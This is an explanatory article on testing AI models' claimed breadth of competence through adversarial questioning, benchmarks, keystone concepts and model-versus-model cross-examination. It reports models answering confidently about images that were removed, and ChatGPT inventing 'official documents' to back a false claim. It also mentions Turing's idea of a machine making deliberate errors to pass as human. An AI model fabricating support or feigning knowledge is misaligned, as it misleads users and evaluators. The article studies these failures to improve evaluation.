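# Adversarial questioning as a test of an AI system's claimed breadth of competence

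## What is being tested, and what counts as adversarial questioning?

Adversarial questioning tests how far an AI system's competence extends. A person or another model asks the system a short series of questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and tries to find where the answers go wrong. The systems tested are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write in the same confident style about contract law, coal chemistry and tax, so a non-specialist can't easily tell which answers rest on knowledge.

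Breadth is the range of fields in which a system reaches a stated standard. Depth is how specialised the questions in one field can become before its answers fail.

### Three claims about breadth

A claim of competence "in everything" can mean three things. Here $F$ is the number of fields, and $a_f$ is the share of questions in field $f$ that a system answers correctly.

- The average claim is that accuracy over all fields together is high: $\frac{1}{F}\sum_f a_f \geq t$ for some threshold $t$.
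- The minimum claim is that $a_f \geq t$ in every single field.
- The expert claim is that $a_f \geq e_f$ in every field, where $e_f$ is the score of a qualified specialist in that field.

Suppose a system scores 90% in 41 fields and 20% in a forty-second. Its average is 88%, so at a threshold of 80% the average claim is true but the minimum claim is false. One bad field is enough to refute the minimum claim or the expert claim. An examiner who looks for weak fields may therefore need only a few questions to refute either claim, but would need far more to confirm one.

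Developers switch between these three claims. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that the company's new model GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", according to Fortune (2025). Taken literally, that is the expert claim. DIGIT reported that Elon Musk had called his own system, Grok, "better than PhD level". OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), reports a more modest measurement. On an internal benchmark of tasks from over 40 occupations, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases. That figure is an average, so a model could match specialists on nearly every logistics task and almost no legal ones and still reach it.

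The wording for 2026 models is just as broad. OpenAI's page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, describes the company's September 2026 flagship as "built for all the work businesses need to get done" and as state of the art in six areas, including science and cybersecurity. "State of the art" compares a model with its rivals and sets no absolute standard. In the launch post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, the model has the highest listed score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, at 41.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions from many subjects, it scores 57.2% with tools, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless told reporters he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, though he left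 users to decide whether Astra fits the definition.

Models also make claims about themselves in conversation. On OpenAI's internal benchmark for inaccurate statements about a model's own capabilities, Astra's rate was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This overall rate doesn't show whether Astra overstates its knowledge of a particular field.

Averages do hide weak fields in practice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics. The topics fell into six domains, including law, health and software engineering, and the top models across the six came from three different laboratories. General ability was also a poor guide to performance. Minimax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on a general intelligence index but badly on this test.

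### Why fluency can outrun knowledge

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text. The usual measure of success is perplexity, where lower is better:

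$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) treats perplexity as a poor measure of what a model knows about a field because the sum weights every token equally, whether or not it carries the field's facts.

Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. A model that answers 28.0 gets the unit, the phrasing and the rough magnitude right, which is all an outsider would go by, but the number is wrong. This is called fluent imitation, which means answering with the style and vocabulary of an expert but without the accuracy, or without the ability to apply the content.

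Training after the first stage can make overconfidence worse. Most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so models score higher by guessing. Jackson and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute much of the overconfidence to this. The tendency varies greatly between models. When OpenAI removed all the images from a set of questions about charts, its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

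A model's confidence is a better guide to its accuracy in some fields than in others. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how well confidence predicted whether trivia answers were right in four small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generation. For all four, it predicted this least well in science and technology. Larger current models may behave differently, but an examiner who finds a model's tone a reliable guide on sport has no reason to assume the same on chemistry.

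### From the oral examination to the probe

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing noted that the game, without the human competitor, was already often used as an oral examination, or viva voce, to discover whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

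His specimen viva concerns Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. The witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness now has to explain that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each follow-up removes the reason the witness has just given, and a memorised commentary on the sonnet would be unlikely to cover the last step.

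The full imitation game rewards a machine for seeming human, even if it does so by making mistakes that would count against it in a test of competence. In another of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the witness answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would introduce mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

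In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version of Turing's test with specialist questions. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on expert systems (programs with knowledge of one narrow domain), thought that Turing's test mainly examined breadth, and he wanted to test the quality of reasoning. The organisers pick three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the computer plays against a member of the US National Academy. Another member from the same field questions both without knowing which is which, asking for solutions, explanations and theories as one would with a colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with new pairs of experts to improve the statistics. The computer passes if the judge in one of the three fields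 cannot reliably tell it from the human.

This is closer to a test of competence than Turing's version, because the judge can recognise a wrong answer, but the verdict is still about identity. Feigenbaum himself noted the paradox that an ultraintelligent computer would be easy to pick out, since it would offer theories that no human had yet reached. The passing rule is also nearly the reverse of the minimum claim, because a machine that fools the astrophysicist but fails in the other two fields still passes. He also suggested confining the conversation to each field's jargon, to spare the machine ordinary English. That removed a hard part of the task in 2003, but jargon is the easy part for a language model.

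Take the human competitor out, ask whether the answers are right instead of who gave them, and the result is a probe: one short sequence of questions on one claim or field, ending in a verdict. A probe has six parts:

- the examiner, the person or model that chooses and asks the questions;
- the examinee, the AI system under questioning, including any search or other tools it may use;
- the order of the questions, meaning how each depends on the answers before it;
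- the source of correct answers, which may be a textbook, a calculation or a specialist's own knowledge;
- the grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer is right, who may or may not be the examiner;
- the rule that turns the graded answers into a verdict.

Turing's viva leaves some of these open. The interrogator both asks the questions and grades the answers, with only his own feel for English to go by. Turing sets no rule beyond his wish for "satisfactory and sustained" answers.

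The rule matters more than it might seem. By plain accuracy on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at 39% beats Claude 4.1 Opus at 36%. Jackson and colleagues rank the models by a different formula:

$$\mathrm{OI} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions that it failed to get right, which comes to about half of all the questions and puts its index near −10. Claude 4.1 Opus declined more often and scored 4.8, the best result of the 36. The formula has a quirk of its own, since a model that declined every question would score 0 and take fourth place.

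The moves open to an examiner, and the ways a probe can mislead, have names as well.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cross-examination | Questioning that looks for contradictions between a claim and the examinee's other answers |
| Drilling down | Asking each next question about something the examinee has just mentioned, at a more specialised level |
| Foil | An invented term, person or concept among real ones, to see whether the examinee claims to know it |
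| False premise | An untrue assumption inside a question |
| Keystone | A set of questions that only a person who understands a concept would answer correctly |
| Flip | A change of answer after a challenge that brings no new evidence |
| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy |
| Red teaming | A deliberate search for a system's failures by people or programs acting as opponents |
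| Reliability | The degree to which a repeat of the probe, or another examiner or grader, gives the same verdict |
| Validity | The degree to which the verdict tracks the competence in question |

### Fixed benchmarks and adaptive questions

The common alternative to a probe is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, the same for every model. AA-Omniscience is a good example because Jackson and colleagues specify all its parts. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the replies because it agreed with human graders better than the other models they tried. Scores barely changed across ten repeat runs on a sample of models. An examiner who asks twenty questions based on a hunch can't estimate an average or rank 36 models nearly as well.

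The same design also causes the weaknesses. Nobody can ask the model why the figure for coke is 24.8 or what follows from it, so the score measures whether the model can recall the figure, not whether it can use it. Old questions, or the material behind them, can also turn up in training data. OpenAI raised this worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original but 39.0% on a new version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder, and these figures can't separate that explanation from exposure in training. Either way, Astra's perfect score on the original was a poor predictor of its score on the newer flaws.

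An examiner who writes questions on the spot is less likely to use stale material. She can press on a doubtful answer, ask for an application, and spend the whole session on whichever field looks weakest. But two models get different questions, so their results are hard to compare, and much depends on the examiner's skill. Anyone who searches long enough will probably find an error in any system, so a failure is weak evidence unless the examiner also reports how many questions it took to find.

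Adaptive questioning isn't always adversarial. A computerised school test that gives harder questions after right answers is adaptive, but it is designed to estimate the pupil's level accurately. An adversarial examiner picks questions that are likely to produce a failure, so the resulting error rate doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. It therefore makes sense to test the average claim with benchmarks and the minimum and expert claims with adversarial questions, especially in fields that the benchmarks cover thinly.

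### What the examinee may use

The coke question tests a model's memory when the model works alone, but it tests very little when the model has a search engine. Jackson and colleagues allowed no tools because they wanted to measure what the models know without looking anything up. Claims about commercial products, however, usually concern the model together with its tools, so a closed-book failure does not refute them. Memory and search are not independent abilities, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model has to recognise an acronym before it can search for it sensibly.

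Time limits and retries also affect results. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does from its compiled form alone, Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one attempt at each task and 99.2% with four. Examiners who allowed different numbers of attempts would therefore report different results for the same model. OpenAI also warns against directly comparing mathematics results obtained with tools to those obtained without them.

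In some products, the model being tested can change partway through a probe. At launch, GPT-5 used a router that sent most questions to a quick model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Asking it to "think hard about this" could change the routing. After a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version took over. The claim comparing GPT-5 with experts in 40 occupations applied to GPT-5 with reasoning, so a user whose question went to the quick model was not testing the system the claim described.

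For these reasons, a probe's record needs to include the model version, the settings, the tools, the number of attempts and the date. A verdict can change with the date alone. In November 2025, the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39%. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 68%. The comparison is approximate because the organisation can update the questions.

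## What can a few correct answers show?

An oral examination covers only a small part of its subject, yet a candidate who does well can usually handle the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is because people misunderstand things in only a few ways, which follow patterns. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the right count is five, seven and five) will get haiku after haiku wrong in the same way, so a single well-chosen poem exposes the mistake.

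This reasoning applies to concepts, not to isolated facts. A concept here is a set of rules that sorts things into instances and non-instances, such as the rules for what counts as a haiku. The year of Lincoln's birth and the heat content of coal coke are isolated facts. A model can get the heat content of coke right and every other figure about coke wrong.

### Keystones

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of strings $S\subseteq\mathcal{X}$ such that

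$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

Suppose people hold only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct one, one that requires a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, and one that accepts any three-line poem. If we ask a candidate whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, the correct answer is no, but both mistaken interpretations lead to yes, so this one poem is a keystone.

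Without the assumption that only three interpretations exist, twenty poems can be labelled in $2^{20}$ ways, or just over a million. Each right answer halves the number of labellings that remain, so five right answers still leave 32,768. The short examination worked almost entirely because the list of human mistakes was short.

Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that a language model can have. It might include "5-7-5, unless the poem mentions snow". A model with that interpretation passes the keystone but mislabels every haiku about snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly all facade, and they call each string the model gets wrong a potemkin. They show that keystones are valid for models if $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$. It would be enough for $\mathcal{F}_l$ to be a subset of $\mathcal{F}_h$, but nobody has shown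 that either condition holds.

Under this argument, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But the score does not show that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

### The rhyme example

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When Mancoridis and colleagues had it write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered, when asked, that the words didn't rhyme.

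It is hard to find a misconception that would lead a person to all three answers. Someone who had confused ABAB with AABB would have given the wrong explanation, and someone with a poor ear would have thought the verse was fine. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that no human understanding of the concept fits that combination of answers.

That seems a little strong, since a tired student could also explain the scheme, get the verse wrong and admit the mistake. The example also fits the formal framework awkwardly, because $f$ gives each string one label, and GPT-4o gave the right label when it judged its own verse. There is an error only if writing the verse counts as claiming that it rhymes. Then the model has labelled the same string both 1 and 0, and no single function $f$ describes its labels. The example is better evidence of a gap between explaining a rhyme scheme and producing one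 than of a strange idea of rhyme.

### The experiment

To find out how common the gap is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The test covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, they then looked at three kinds of use:

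- classifying, which meant deciding whether an example was an instance of the concept;
- generating, which meant constructing an instance that met extra conditions;
- editing, which meant changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate, but not the other two, so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The raw classification error rate was about 27%.

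Their results look less uniform by domain. The figures below are simple averages over the seven models, after reversing the doubling of the classification errors.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has the lowest error rate for classifying examples and by far the highest for generating them. Gemini 2.0 Flash misclassified 18% of the game theory examples and failed every task that asked it to generate one. Each model had at most nine such generation tasks, so the individual rates are rough, but the gap is large. The overall editing figure also mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

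One of the construction tasks shows what a definition leaves out. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities, and neither can gain by changing theirs. The task is to invent a game with two players and two actions each, in which Player 1 takes the first action with a given probability, say 0.3. Here is a solution, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

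| | Player 2, first action | Player 2, second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, first action | 3, 8 | 6, 1 |
| Player 1, second action | 7, 2 | 4, 5 |

Player 2 will randomise only if both actions pay the same on average, and they do:

$$0.3\times 8+0.7\times 2 \;=\; 0.3\times 1+0.7\times 5 \;=\; 3.8.$$

So Player 1's probability depends on Player 2's payoffs. The usual definition doesn't mention this, and someone who had only memorised the definition might well adjust the wrong player's numbers. (Player 1 is indifferent when Player 2 takes the first action a third of the time, which completes the equilibrium.)

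### Enlarging the keystone

Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a definition may be too easy a keystone, since a teacher might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystones that combined the definition with several correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten more classifications right. Larger keystones improved the results only modestly.

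Ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that errs at random on 27% of questions would meet it about 4% of the time, and one that errs on 5% would meet it 60% of the time. But the modest gains are still informative. If a model either had a concept or lacked it, a few correct classifications would quickly show which, and success on the remaining questions would jump. A small rise is more consistent with errors scattered across most concepts.

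### Models as their own graders

The second procedure needs no human graders. Mancoridis and colleagues began with a check on nine models, the earlier seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model wrote five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each was an instance. They called the rate of disagreement between the model's judgments and its original labels "incoherence" and doubled it as before.

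The overall score was 0.22, meaning models contradicted themselves on about 11% of items. GPT-4o did so on 32% and o3-mini on under 2%. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about half the time, no better than chance. Such a contradiction proves, without an answer key, that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

The full procedure started from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers in a separate query. It also graded versions of the answers to which it had deliberately added a subtle error, because a model that approves everything would otherwise look consistent. About 31% of the gradings were failures, which gives a doubled failure rate of 0.62.

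In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude answered third cousins, which is right because the two people's nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but it marked this answer wrong when grading it.

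Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this still counts as misunderstanding, because a grader who understood the concept would have accepted the answer. They call 0.62 a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. But the bound depends on treating every disagreement as a conceptual failure. If a model tried to introduce an error but its new version was still correct, the grader would be right to approve it, yet the approval would count as a failure.

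### Objections, and what is known of later models

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that a correct definition shows understanding in people. It argues that students memorise definitions and standard problems, and pass exams without deep understanding. If a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people, then a model that defines a concept and misapplies it is failing as people do. The enlarged keystones partly answer this objection, but only with classification questions.

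The post also complains that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that people would fail too with selected errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but selected examples can't establish a rate. The post's author only guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. The experiment shows that these models often misapplied concepts they had defined, but without a measured human rate, it doesn't show how unusual that is.

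The post is right that the doubling makes the results harder to read, but its corrected table wrongly halves the generating and editing rates as well. GPT-4o's failure rate on the nine game theory constructions was 0.78, or seven out of nine, and halving it would give three and a half failures, which is impossible.

The grading is uneven. Programs checked the game theory constructions and edits, while Mancoridis and colleagues judged the definitions and the literary work. For the biases, they took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. Models did worst at classifying these posts but did well at writing examples of the same biases, which other experts judged. Ambiguity in many of the posts would explain this gap better than a misunderstanding of the biases would.

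The extra conditions are also a problem because a response can break one even if its author understands the concept. For example, some literary prompts banned adjectives, and some game theory prompts required every number in the payoff table to be different.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 32 concepts on the models of 2026. *PotARCin* (2026) comes closest, using ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Five models had to write each rule as a computer program, which counted as correct if it solved all the puzzle's examples. The test then compared the program with the same model's other answers about the rule. For instance, when a model proposed an input grid and an output grid, running its program on the input should have produced the output. The models frequently contradicted their own correct programs.

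This removes the dispute over who grades the definitions, and a working program is much harder to recite than a sentence from a textbook. But rules invented for a puzzle differ greatly from established concepts like Pareto optimality, so the result doesn't show how often current models fail on those concepts.

### Stored answers

A more extreme way to answer well without understanding is to look everything up. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that does this for whole conversations. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. They might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

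1. The interrogator types sentence A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is over.

Block's machine gives a sensible reply to anything, yet it has, in his words, "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the cleverness belongs to its programmers. It could pass a longer test with a longer list of replies, so on this argument no finite conversation can prove intelligence.

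Block considers the obvious objection that the list is impossibly long. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are $(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

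The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that logical point and adds a weak physical condition: the machine has to fit in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long such a machine could last. He takes speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information a word, which comes to $\beta\approx 16.7$ bits a second. About $2^{\beta t}$ different conversations of $t$ seconds are then possible, and a store of $M$ bits runs out at

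$$t=\frac{\log_2 M}{\beta}.$$

A store that filled the whole universe, with one bit in each Planck volume (a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across), would last for about 37 seconds of conversation. Signals from its far parts would arrive too late to be useful, which cuts the time to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last less than 6 seconds. Better engineering would add little time, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the required storage by about 100,000.

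This is a convincing answer to anyone who fears that a real machine has stored every conversation. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. The dispute matters less for a probe than it might seem. An examiner testing competence wants to know whether the answers will be right, and a machine with a complete store of right answers would be competent for as long as the store lasted.

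Shieber's figures concern a machine that is ready for every possible question, but the practical danger is a system that stores answers only to the likely ones, which would be enough for an unimaginative examiner. Correct definitions of all 32 concepts in the potemkin experiment would fit on a page or two. Block himself suggests a hybrid machine that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out a word such as "father" and returning a stock question about it. A language model is far more capable than this hybrid, but its training data also contains the standard definitions many times over.

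### Which questions carry the most evidence

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) defines a concept as something like a "compressible rule/definition system", from which a person can produce many instances. A good question is easy to answer with the rule and hard without it. For the literary techniques, Mancoridis and colleagues drew one condition at random from each of three lists of 20. Each concept therefore had 8,000 possible construction prompts, but only one possible request for its definition, however the examiner worded it.

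A rough calculation puts numbers on the difference. By Bayes' rule, a right answer multiplies the odds that an examinee is competent by

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{competent})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{imitator})}.$$

Suppose that a competent examinee never fails, and that a fluent imitator succeeds as often as the seven models did on average.

| Kind of question | Imitator's success rate | Effect of one right answer on the odds |
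|---|---|---|
| Define the concept | 94% | × 1.06 |
| Apply it to a given example | 73% | × 1.4 |
| Vary an example so that its status changes | 60% | × 1.7 |
| Construct an example under conditions | 60% | × 1.7 |
| Construct one in game theory | 29% | × 3.4 |

If the answers were independent, ten correct definitions would not quite double the odds, ten correct applications would multiply them by about 25, and ten correct constructions would multiply them by about 165. Answers within one field are not independent, so the true factors are smaller. They are smaller still for a newer model that passes these tasks more often without having grasped the rule, and an examiner would then need stricter conditions or less familiar concepts to get equally strong evidence.

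A wrong definition is stronger evidence against competence than a failed construction. A competent examinee should almost never get a definition wrong, so even one wrong definition is serious. A failed construction may only mean that the examinee overlooked a side condition, so the examiner should check which part went wrong before counting it against the examinee.

Construction tasks also take more work to grade. Someone has to read a sonnet and check its meter, whereas a short program can check a payoff table. For an examiner with time for only a few questions, the best choice is a construction task that sets new conditions and can be checked mechanically.

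## How does cross-examination find errors without an answer key?

A cross-examiner can sometimes show that an examinee is wrong without knowing the right answer, by asking questions that expose contradictions. In a 2023 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3 generated the claim that the composer Igor Stravinsky was born in Zagreb. When asked where he was born, it answered Oranienbaum, in Russia. Someone who had never heard of Stravinsky could tell that at least one of these statements was false.

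A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. In another exchange from the same experiment, the examinee correctly claimed that the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When asked which club he joined that year, it answered Sporting CP. When asked for proof, it replied that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer. An examiner who trusted the later answers would reject a true claim.

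Consistent answers prove even less, because false statements can also agree with each other. A student who believes that the First World War began in 1915 and ended in 1919 will say that it lasted four years, which is consistent with both wrong dates. So consistency is evidence of truth only if false claims contradict the examinee's other answers more often than true claims do, and that has to be measured.

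### The protocol

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, measured it with one language model as the examiner and another, or a second copy of the same one, as the examinee. The examinee first answers a factual question in the form of a claim. The cross-examination then runs as follows:

1. The examiner receives the claim, with instructions to check it, and writes its opening questions.
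2. The examinee answers them with its claim in view.
3. The examiner reads the answers and decides whether it has follow-up questions. If it does, it asks them, and this step repeats until it has no more or reaches the limit of five turns.
4. The examiner gives a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". If it gives neither, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example from Cohen and colleagues, the examiner tested the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. It asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, whether Hera has any association with marriage, and whether other gods do. The examinee named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage, but also called Hera the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After one follow-up question about Hymenaeus's role, the examiner rejected the claim.

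The contradiction came from the first question, which only repeated the original one. The verdict is also debatable. The examinee had confirmed that Hera is the goddess of marriage, so the claim is false only if "god" excludes goddesses.

An examination took six or seven questions on average. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the transcripts and found that about 60% contained a rephrasing of the claim. Better questions broke the claim into parts. To check whether Edmund is the second oldest of the four siblings in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, the examiner asked for their birth order, their ages and the name of the second child on the list. Other questions tested an implication of the claim. To check whether Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, for example, the examiner asked whether he is known for directing films. This question is weak because Affleck could be a well-known director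 without having directed *The Town*.

### The results in 2023

Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: LAMA (fill-in-the-blank sentences), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (questions real users had asked), and PopQA (which includes many obscure people and works). The models had no documents or search. GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the version based on GPT-3.5) each examined a copy of itself, and ChatGPT also examined Meta's small LLaMA-7B. Newer models have since replaced all three.

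The examiner had no answer key, but Cohen and colleagues used one afterwards to score its verdicts. They measured precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. They compared cross-examination with two baselines. In one, they asked the examinee whether it was sure of its claim. In the other, they told it to reply "I don't know" if it was unsure, and counted that reply as a rejection.

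These are the figures for ChatGPT in both roles, with precision before recall, in percent.

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 82.3 / 25.2 | 79.9 / 17.9 | 85.2 / 29.1 | 78.4 / 35.7 |
| "I don't know" | 49.1 / 52.4 | 48.7 / 66.5 | 62.5 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 61.1 |
| One cross-examination | 85.1 / 70.7 | 82.8 / 71.6 | 74.5 / 74.9 | 83.6 / 77.1 |
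| Majority of three | 86.6 / 75.8 | 84.5 / 80.8 | 82.3 / 76.1 | 87.0 / 84.0 |
| One, without follow-ups | 83.8 / 68.1 | 82.3 / 69.7 | 74.8 / 72.1 | 82.0 / 73.3 |

(The precision of 74.5 is probably a misprint, since the combined score printed beside it implies about 81.)

ChatGPT rarely expressed doubt when asked if it was sure, so asking missed most of its errors. Cross-examination caught about three times as many on average, with similar precision. But it isn't clear that all the rejections came from contradictions. The ChatGPT examiner reached no clear verdict on 14.8% of claims, and each of these counted as a rejection even if the examiner had found no contradiction. The published rates imply that it rejected about 32% of claims in total, so nearly half of the rejections could have been made by default. The default may still be a sensible rule, because an examiner is probably undecided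 more often when the answers are muddled.

Cohen and colleagues also tested false claims that the models had generated on request, such as "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica". Using a majority vote of three, ChatGPT rejected between 87% and 99% of these, depending on the dataset, compared with 76% to 84% of ordinary errors. A model that gives a wrong answer on request can often produce the right one too, and its other answers will be consistent with the right one, but when a model is mistaken, it may give no answers that contradict the mistake.

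### What the follow-up questions added

Cohen and colleagues report a large drop in performance when they removed the follow-up rounds. For GPT-3 on Natural Questions, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 78.0 to 68.3. However, the 78.0 came from taking the majority result of three examinations, while a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5.

A single examination gives a fairer comparison than a vote over three. The three examinations differ because the examiner samples its follow-up questions at random, so without follow-ups a vote would add little. With a single examination, removing the follow-ups lowered ChatGPT's recall by 2 to 4 points. GPT-3's recall rose on three of the four datasets, while its precision fell by 2 to 5 points.

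The adaptive part of the protocol helped only a little, which is some evidence against the idea that choosing each question based on earlier answers makes a probe powerful. However, the examiners were 2023 models, and their follow-ups often rephrased earlier questions. A specialist or a newer model might ask better follow-ups.

### Errors that fit together

In about 80% of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given a false answer to at least one of the examiner's questions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the examinee may hold a large set of false beliefs that agree with each other.

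In one example, the claim being tested was that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, ChatGPT answered that an octahedron has eight triangular faces, 12 edges, and eight vertices at which three edges meet. The examiner accepted the claim. The vertex and edge counts are consistent with each other, since eight vertices with three edges each would give $8\times 3/2=12$ edges. But for any convex solid with $V$ vertices, $E$ edges and $F$ faces, Euler's formula requires $V-E+F=2$, and these answers give $8-12+8=4$. An examiner who knew the formula could have found this contradiction without knowing how many vertices an octahedron has, so at least some failures of cross-examination are due to the examiner.

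Other errors may never produce a contradiction. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. They tested for this by taking the model's most probable answer, sampling 15 more with some randomness, and checking whether all 16 meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

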